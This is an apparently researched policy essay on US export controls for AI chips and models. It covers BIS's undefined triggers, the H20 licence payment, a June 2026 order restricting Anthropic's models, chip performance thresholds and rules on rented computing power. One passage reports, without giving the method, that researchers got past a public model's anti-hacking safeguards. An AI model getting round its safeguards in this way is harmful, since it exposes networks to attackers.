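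The May guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice", but BIS did not define "bona fide" or give a timeline (Holland & Knight, 2026). Hawkins also reported a dispute over whether non-enforcement had weakened a separate rule requiring chip manufacturers to check who their customers are. BIS denied that it had. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls, although trade lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that the guidance was closer to a clarification than a new restriction. When a rule's status is unclear, its target can mistake a restatement of the rule for a new penalty. BIS did not repeal the Diffusion Rule until November 2026.

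### Stockpiling, evasion and outdated rules

Advance notice also helps buyers whom the government wants to restrict. In June 2023 the Netherlands announced that from September its companies would need licences to export some advanced chipmaking machines. China's share of machine sales by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, rose from 8% in the first quarter of that year to 46% in the third. ASML said it was largely filling older orders, so stockpiling does not explain the whole increase. But Chinese chipmakers had a strong incentive to take delivery before the licensing requirement began.

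Stockpiling depends on knowing the date of a restriction, and a government can publish an exact condition without giving weeks of warning. In October 2023, BIS published new chip thresholds that were due to take effect a month later, but within a week it told Nvidia that they applied to its most powerful chips immediately. Nvidia lost the notice period for those chips but still knew exactly which chips the rule covered. A vague trigger also doesn't prevent stockpiling if the date of the decision is public. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* examines how importers built up inventories ahead of the yearly votes on China's tariffs, when nobody knew how Congress would vote.

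Evasion is a harder problem, because a front company can learn from an exact ownership rule what it needs to hide. Hawkins describes a 2024 case in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made millions of processors for a company that passed them to Huawei, the Chinese technology firm. Vaguer wording might have let officials act on suspicion, but it would not have helped TSMC identify the real customer. Customer checks address that problem more directly, and manufacturers can carry them out only if they know what to look for.

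Fixed rules also become outdated quickly when chips improve every year. Scheduled reviews could address this, and after the October 2023 update the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted press reports that further updates would come at least annually. With a schedule, companies know when the rules may change but not how. The votes on China's tariffs were also yearly reviews, and they created uncertainty because Congress could decide on any grounds. A review would probably disturb investment less if BIS published its criteria beforehand, for example that it would raise a threshold once chips of that power were widely available from other countries. Publishing the criteria would limit BIS's freedom to respond to surprises, so it would also need an emergency power, and companies would then have to judge how often it might use that power.

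Advisory opinions let a company ask how BIS reads a rule before shipping anything. They work poorly when they are private. Outsiders can't tell whether the disputed opinion of spring 2026 exists, and competitors couldn't have relied on it if it did. BIS could publish opinions with the company's name removed, but even a public opinion lasts only until the policy changes. BIS had long advised that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing power, and companies cited that advice widely. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule of November 2026 as a significant exception to that advice.

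Transition periods protect companies that made commitments under the old rules, but they also give buyers time to stockpile. The November rule limited stockpiling by letting goods already on their way continue under the old terms only if they arrived within 30 days. Data centres already serving Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Such transitions cover existing shipments and customers without encouraging a rush of new orders.

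Predictability also depends on keeping deadlines. The rule on chip manufacturers' customer checks set a cut-off of April 13, 2026, which BIS (2026) postponed in a notice scheduled for publication on April 9. The delay helped companies that were not ready, but those that had spent money to meet the original date gained nothing and have less reason to prepare early for the next deadline.

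## The argument from arbitrary enforcement

Critics of undefined triggers argue that officials who do not have to state a condition for imposing controls can freely hurt some companies and favour others, and can even sell exemptions, because courts have no stated condition to check their decisions against. This problem differs from unpredictability, which harms everyone who has to plan around the controls.

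The US Supreme Court dealt with a power of this kind in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). Anyone running a laundry in a wooden building in San Francisco needed the consent of the city's supervisors, who had no criteria to follow. The supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved about 80 non-Chinese applicants, and the Court ruled against the city largely because of those numbers. Nobody outside the government can compile such numbers for is-informed letters, because BIS does not publish the letters.

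Some modern evidence suggests favouritism in trade policy. After the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, American companies could apply to exempt particular products. Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas found in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* that companies with stronger ties to Republicans were more likely to succeed, while donors to Democrats were less likely to. The lower success rate of Democratic donors would be hard to explain by the better lawyers that politically active companies may have. Export licensing may work differently, and it is hard to study in the same way because licences are confidential.

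### Fuller's requirements and vague laws

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and that officials must apply them as written. BIS addresses an is-informed letter to one company and keeps it private, so the letter is neither general nor public. It comes closer to being clear, because a company that receives one usually knows what it may not ship.

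Fuller's requirement that officials apply the law as written is the hardest to enforce when a trigger is undefined. If officials have announced no condition, nobody can show that they departed from one. But Fuller also warned that false precision can do more harm than honest vagueness, and thought that lawmakers could often rely on common-sense standards from ordinary life. Relying on them works less well for AI exports, because such standards have not had time to develop.

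American courts enforce part of Fuller's list through the vagueness doctrine, which they derive from the constitutional guarantee of due process. A law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The doctrine applies to trade controls, but only weakly. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said economic regulation faces a looser test, because businesses can study the rules and ask the regulator what they mean. The Court also tolerates more vagueness where the penalties are civil or where the law punishes only those who knew what they were doing. Export crimes require a wilful violation, and courts have repeatedly rejected vagueness challenges from convicted exporters.

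The doctrine is also poorly suited to undefined triggers. A company faces punishment for ignoring an is-informed letter, which may itself be clear. The vague phrase, "unacceptable risk", governs when officials may send one. Most firms on the Entity List have a further problem, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

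Courts are stricter when the government determines that an item is controlled only after it has been exported. In *United States v. Wu* (2013), a federal appeals court upheld the munitions export law against a vagueness challenge but threw out two convictions under it. The trial judge had told the jury to accept the State Department's finding that the parts were on the control list, although officials had made that finding after the exports. BIS avoids this problem with an is-informed letter, which applies to future shipments.

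### The H20 letter and the 15% payment

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to stay within BIS's published thresholds. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that it still needed a licence to sell the chip there. According to Nvidia's securities filing that month, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion it had warned of in April (Nvidia, 2025). On its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, the company said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion, the chip had no market outside China, and the government had allowed no grace period. It also said it had sold the H20 with the previous administration's approval. So a company could follow the published numbers exactly and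 still lose billions of dollars because of a letter.

In July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would receive licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a deal with China over rare earth magnets. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China, and said he had first asked for 20%. Nvidia reported in its quarterly filing that month that officials expected 15% or more of this revenue but had published no regulation requiring it.

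Some officials argued for granting the licences on the grounds that selling China weaker American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. But that argument does not explain why Nvidia had to pay 15% of the revenue. The payment did not make the H20 safer, so it could not justify sales if the chip was too dangerous to sell in April, and Nvidia should not have had to pay if the chip was safe.

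The strongest legal objection is that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government may charge exporters for a service, but in *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the cargo's value rather than on how much the exporter used the port. The chip payment has the same flaw, since it would come to $690 million on $4.6 billion of sales, whatever it cost BIS to process the licences. ECRA also prohibits fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

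The government could answer that the companies agreed to pay, and that chips made in Taiwan might never be exported from an American state. The point about Taiwan might defeat the constitutional objection if the chips go straight to China, but it does not overcome the statutory ban on fees, and an agreement to pay in return for a licence looks very much like a fee. A court may never decide the question, because Nvidia and AMD preferred paying to losing the Chinese market, and an ordinary taxpayer has no standing to sue. For the more powerful H200, the administration switched in January 2026 to a 25% import duty, which avoids the ban on export taxes.

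### The order against Anthropic

On Friday, June 12, 2026, Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

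Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Such a demand comes close to breaking Fuller's requirement that a law be possible to obey. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

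The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The public learned the legal grounds only when Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Lutnick had relied on an ECRA provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted by Dawn said the department had never used that provision. Lutnick had also relied on a BIS rule about the risk that goods will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

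Neither ground fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule covers a short list of countries, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. It is also unclear whether a company exports a model by letting foreigners use it. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, and BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

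The department could argue that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. This argument is unpersuasive, according to the Harvard Law Review, because of how BIS treats ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code, which programmers write and read, counts as an export. Giving them object code, the version a computer runs, does not, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

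### The government's case

The government's defence is that it faced an emergency. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Within days, Amazon researchers reportedly got past some of those safeguards. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the company refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours before turning to export controls.

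If a public model could help foreign intelligence services break into American networks, waiting months for a formal rule would have been reckless. A letter also restricts only the company that receives it. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from other departments. Congress gave BIS this power, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis.

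Anthropic disputed how serious the threat was. It said the bypass had exposed a small number of minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order. Outsiders could not tell which account was right because they could not see the government's assessment.

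They also couldn't rule out retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The order could still have been a sincere response to a real danger, but without a published standard for triggering such orders, even honest officials can't easily prove that.

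The controls ended in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, but the law firm Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for doing so. The restrictions were therefore lifted through a private bargain, and the trigger for a second order was as undefined as the trigger for the first.

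### From one letter to a licensing system

OpenAI's experience two weeks later weakens the claim that the government was targeting only Anthropic. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider launch. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated the delay as an answer to whether Anthropic was a special case. The government still treated the two companies differently, since it made a request to OpenAI before launch but issued an order to Anthropic after launch.

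The United States has no formal licensing system for AI models. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. The technology policy analyst Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only. In his view, no single step created a licensing system, but the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Companies have seen Anthropic lose its main products overnight, so they will not treat the government's requests as optional.

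Kessler more or less confirmed this at the July hearing. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it.

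A licensing system could be a good idea, and Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Conner objects to licensing without published standards. He imagines an administration giving its own party early access before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that either has happened, but it would be hard to find out because the framework is secret.

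### The Affiliates Rule when its suspension ran out

Officials can also bargain away a precisely worded control, as they did with the Affiliates Rule in the truce over Chinese rare earths. The rule applies when listed firms' combined stakes in a foreign company reach 50%, such as when one owns 30% and another owns 20%. BIS issued the rule, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced its suspension in a television interview on October 30, 2025 (ArentFox Schiff, 2025).

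The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026 unless BIS acted again. On September 23, 2026, Bessent said that the truce would last two more months, but BIS did not immediately extend the suspension to match. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), companies were left to assume that it would.

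On November 5, four days before the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring found no substantive public reason for the extension beyond the need to extend the earlier pause. BIS had not considered the public comments on the rule, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

Suspending the rule was less arbitrary than the H20 and Anthropic cases, because every exporter got the same treatment and governments often trade concessions. But the truce did not make listed firms' subsidiaries less risky, so officials suspended the rule for reasons unrelated to its purpose.

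### What courts can review

The Administrative Procedure Act usually lets courts overturn a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks support in the evidence, but ECRA exempts BIS's export-control decisions from this review. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its legal authority. It is also entitled to a formal hearing before BIS fines it.

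*Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard it is to challenge a listing in court. BIS had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over forced labour in Xinjiang, which the company denied. A federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing. Because ordinary review was not available, the company had to show that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory command in the statute, and showing that BIS's evidence was weak would not have been enough.

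In Anthropic's separate case against the Pentagon, by contrast, the government had to produce the record behind the blacklisting, which the judge called "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court ruled for Anthropic in August, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department's designation of Anthropic*. A company that suspects BIS of retaliation could also bring a constitutional claim, but the claim would be much harder to prove without the internal record.

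The June order is more open to challenge than most BIS decisions because the main objection concerns the department's legal authority rather than the strength of its evidence. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. Anthropic restored Fable 5 eight days later. Officials can do a lot of damage with a short-lived order before a judge rules on it.

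The Supreme Court has been more willing to limit what the president can do in an emergency than to question whether there is one. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, it held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Trump had relied on his power under the act to "regulate" imports. The majority pointed out that the same provision covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so Congress was unlikely to have meant "regulate" to include taxing. The Court did not decide whether the emergencies Trump had declared were genuine.

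This reasoning strengthens the case against the H20 payment, since a power to license exports does not obviously include a power to take a share of the proceeds. It is less useful against is-informed letters because Congress authorised them explicitly, so a challenger has to find a limit in the wording of the authorisation.

### Secret evidence and selective enforcement

The government can publish the condition that triggers a restriction while keeping its evidence secret. Defenders of undefined triggers reply that the government often can't publish its reasons. A notice explaining how to bypass Fable's safeguards would have helped attackers, and naming an intelligence source could get someone killed. But the government could announce, for example, that it will restrict a model whose safeguards fail to stop it from writing working attacks on critical infrastructure, without revealing how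 it tests for this.

A federal appeals court reached a similar compromise for foreign investment in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), in which a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. The court held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its property, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence. That right would not help a company whose case depends entirely on classified material, but in June the government's main evidence seems to have been a technical demonstration that Anthropic had already reviewed.

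Publishing the condition lets companies design around it. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but Tech Policy Press warns that developers can stay below it by improving a model after training. It recommends using any threshold as an initial screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

Defenders can also reply that officials enforce defined rules selectively, as they later did with ZTE. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had made false statements about complying with its earlier settlement, and cut it off from American parts, as the settlement allowed. The trigger was clear and ZTE had met it. The next month Trump said too many Chinese jobs were at stake, and in June BIS agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, another $400 million held in escrow and new compliance measures.

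Selective enforcement can even be worse under an exact rule if the rule is so broad that many companies break it. Officials can then punish almost anyone on solid legal grounds. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule created some of this danger, because a later administration could choose which 2025 shipments to prosecute.

The ZTE case still supports defining triggers in one respect. Members of Congress could see which rule ZTE had broken and what the government had given up, and some of them tried, unsuccessfully, to restore the ban. Use of the Entity List is harder to judge. S&P Global cites a count by CSIS showing that BIS added nobody to the list between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008. The listing standard is so broad that some firm must surely have met it in that time, but it is also too loose for anyone to prove that BIS ignored it.

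### Safeguards short of full definition

The Atlantic Council proposes limits on emergency orders against AI models already in public use. The government would publish the capabilities that trigger a review and the level of severity that justifies an order. It would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence, and the company could appeal.

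These safeguards would have had uneven effects in the cases above. Congress would have had the finding on Anthropic by June 14, instead of questioning Kessler after the order ended. A written finding would also have given the company something specific to rebut. The 30-day limit would not have affected the Anthropic order, because the company restored Fable 5 after 19 days, but it would have forced the government to justify the H20 requirement again in May 2025. The test of ongoing harm may be too strict. In June the government was trying to prevent an attack, and this test might have kept it from acting until one happened.

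An expiry date adds little unless renewal requires new evidence. Presidents have to renew national emergencies every year, and they have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 ever since. An appeal also adds little if the officials who made the decision hear it. For AI models, the Atlantic Council proposes to separate risk assessment from enforcement. A Commerce Department testing centre would assess the risk, and BIS could enforce a restriction only on the basis of the centre's written finding. The Atlantic Council recognises that companies may stop sharing information with the centre if their disclosures can be used against them.

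Commerce already has one tool that is both fast and public. Mayer Brown suggests using a holding category on the control list, where BIS can place a new technology while it works out a permanent control. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that helps automate the analysis of satellite images. The control was public, applied to every exporter of that software, and lasted for a year unless BIS extended it. For an AI model, BIS could send a letter on the first day and replace it within weeks with a temporary published control on all models of similar ability. If BIS were unwilling to restrict the similar models, it would have to explain why it had restricted the first one.

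None of this would necessarily have prevented the H20 deal. Congress had already banned licence fees, but officials negotiated the payment anyway, and the companies had little reason to sue, which a clearer ban would not have changed. Congress could require BIS to report any payment connected with a licence and give competitors the right to challenge it in court.

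## Numerical triggers for chips and rented computing power

BIS defines restricted AI chips mainly by numbers rather than by purpose, such as suitability for training advanced models. An exporter can therefore do a short calculation from a chip's specifications to find out whether exporting it requires a licence. Nvidia did the same calculation when designing its products, and repeatedly built chips for China that fell just outside the controls. In November 2026 BIS also set a numerical trigger for rented computing power, because Chinese companies were using data centres in other countries to access chips they could not have imported.

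### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824

Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832, almost the same result. Multiplying by bit length therefore puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

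National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the legal formula as twice the chip's peak multiply-accumulate rate, times the bit length. The rate is doubled because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for data in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, but BIS ignores those speeds.

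TPP does not measure how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips or reads from its own memory, and both omissions later caused problems.

### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to send a chip to China if its processing performance, calculated much like TPP, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS used processing performance because training an AI model takes a huge number of calculations. It used link speed because developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which must constantly share results. Requiring both also left out fast gaming chips, which lack fast links. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for AI, met both thresholds, with a processing performance of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

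The rule covered a chip only if it met all of the conditions. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, which had the H100's processing speed but slower links.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. This covered both the A800 and the H800. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power, BIS also required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. A quarter of an H100, for example, would have a TPP of only 3,958, but its density would still be 19.4, because performance and area shrink together.

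BIS created what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls a "gray zone" below those thresholds. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping chips in this zone, and BIS could then demand a licence. For data-centre chips, the zone began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below even this zone. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 short of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9.

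| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The controls were hard to follow even with exact numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered 43 public comments on the 2022 rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the notice that set the new thresholds. One commenter said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful exports to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. It also consulted its technical advisory committees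 extensively about the new parameters.

### Whether the redesigns discredit the numbers

This history can be read as evidence that a defined trigger can't work for chips, because designers will always make chips that fall just below the threshold. BIS took a year to respond to the A800, and in that time Chinese companies lawfully bought chips that could do most of what the restricted ones could. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers partly made up for the slower links between chips by reorganising how the chips shared their work.

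The other reading is that BIS measured the wrong thing in 2022. Nvidia could slow the H800's links without reducing its processing speed. After BIS made TPP alone enough to require a licence, Nvidia had to cut the H100's TPP by 85% to sell a chip in China without one. If a threshold measures what the government is worried about, the government should be content to let companies sell chips redesigned to fall below it.

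The H20 is much worse than the H100 at training, but running a finished model often depends more on how fast the chip can read from memory. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with about 3,350 for the standard H100. None of the 2023 thresholds covered memory speed. It became more important after 2023, as developers built models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer and began to train models on large amounts of text that the models generated themselves.

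The government stopped H20 sales by letter in April 2025, and the letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. By January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had put memory bandwidth in a published rule, which limited its new case-by-case policy for China to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

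BIS has had to change what it measures as well as the thresholds it sets, and it will probably have to do so again when developers change how they build models. This seems to be more a reason to revise the numbers often and use several at once than a reason to abandon them. Officials working from a vague standard would also have had to notice that memory speed mattered before they could object to the H20. A vague standard would have let them act quickly once they noticed, but the letter already let them do that.

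A company that designs a chip to comply with a numerical threshold also needs some confidence that the government won't block it anyway. In Axios' *White House loosens export control grip* (2025), Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology think tank, said that blocking Nvidia's H20 despite its compliance "sent the wrong signal". Nvidia had had some warning. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold in a way that enabled AI, she would control the new chip the very next day. A company that takes that seriously knows what it may sell today, but not whether it will recover the cost of developing the chip. The government could promise that any chip below the current threshold will stay exempt for, say, a year after the threshold changes. That would protect designers, but China would get another year's supply of any chip that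 had shown the threshold was too loose.

### Smuggling and better algorithms

The 2023 thresholds also made smuggling more attractive. Chinese companies could legally get all of the H100's processing speed from the H800 but only 15% of it from the H20, so those buying H20s had more reason to buy smuggled H100s instead. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports that $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips were allegedly smuggled to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which are far above any threshold, were found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

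Moving a threshold does not stop smugglers, who deal in chips already over it. A precise threshold does make smugglers easier to prosecute, because nobody can plausibly dispute that an H100 needs a licence.

Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold more slowly. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, one chip can do after two years what used to take eight chips of the same power, so a fixed threshold permits the training of increasingly capable models.

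How BIS should respond depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to keep China from training a model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve, and it will eventually cover ordinary products. If the aim is instead to keep China a certain distance behind the United States, the threshold can rise as American chips improve. The January 2026 policy's limit of 21,000 TPP fits the second aim better, since it is more than four times the 2023 threshold of 4,800 and just above the 20,919 of AMD's MI325X. But BIS used this limit to decide which chips get a more lenient review, and chips above 4,800 still need a licence.

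### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

A Chinese company that can't import an H100 can rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. One commenter warned BIS about this after the 2022 rule, and BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate the practice. The National Law Review reports that as demand for advanced chips fell in China, it rose in nearby countries whose data centres could serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

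BIS responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. The rule has been in force since November 19, 2026. In its announcement, BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual phrase as a sign that the departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the countries as Macau and 24 under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it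 or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them, so the rule covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre crosses the threshold when it makes 758 H100s available to such companies. According to the National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s would also be enough. BIS therefore does not have to rewrite the threshold whenever Nvidia releases a faster chip. But TPP compares chips only roughly. The B300's TPP is about 50% higher than the B200's, mostly because the B300 is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them. The two chips are about equally fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so the same limit allows a Chinese customer less training capacity on B300s than on B200s.

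The threshold also limits how fast a customer can compute, but not how much it can compute in total. DeepSeek reported that V3's training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months on its 2,048 H800s. A cluster of 757 chips with the same TPP, just below the threshold, could do that work in about five months if it ran as efficiently. Leading developers now train models on far larger clusters, so the limit is a bigger obstacle to matching them than to repeating DeepSeek's 2024 training run.

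The result can also depend on how a data centre operator connects its sites. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s at each of two sites to Chinese companies. Each site provides 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP, which is well below the threshold. But BIS adds the figures together if the sites are "linked", and the total of 12,665,600 TPP is above the threshold.

BIS also says that an older control applies if a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary user of a data centre, meaning that it uses more than 50% of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes this test from the rule's preamble. The two tests catch different arrangements:

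| Arrangement | Computing power rented to Chinese companies | Over 12,000,000 TPP? | Over 50% for one Chinese company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate sites of 1,000 H100s, with 400 at each rented to Chinese companies | 6.3 million TPP at each site | No | No |
| The same two sites, linked | 12.7 million TPP | Yes | No |
| One site of 500 H100s, with 300 rented to one Chinese company | 4.7 million TPP | No | Yes |
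| One site of 10,000 H100s, with 1,000 rented to Chinese companies | 15.8 million TPP | Yes | No |

BIS expects a supplier to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. A data centre operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies needs BIS's permission for the change. Holland & Knight says the rule also covers data centres whose customer is, for example, a Japanese company training models for a Chinese one.

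The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, worldwide licence requirement and control on model weights. The Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for each customer was 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, which is more than twice the new figure. However, the old allowance covered chips shipped to any customer, while the new figure covers the computing power that a data centre makes available to companies from the listed countries. A French data centre with only French customers can now buy any number of chips without a licence.

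For some countries, BIS used a list instead of a numerical threshold. Exporters now need a licence to ship even small quantities of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, as long as the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), shipments of these chips to about 45 countries need a licence.

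### What the rule leaves to officials

A supplier whose customer passes the 12,000,000 line has to apply for a licence, and BIS decides each application case by case. According to Legal 500, the rule does not settle which factors BIS will consider, though BIS has named some for the five newly listed countries, including how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. Katten notes that direct sales to China mostly still face a presumption of denial. BIS might therefore allow a Chinese company to rent chips abroad that it would refuse to let the company buy, and the threshold does not indicate how often that will happen.

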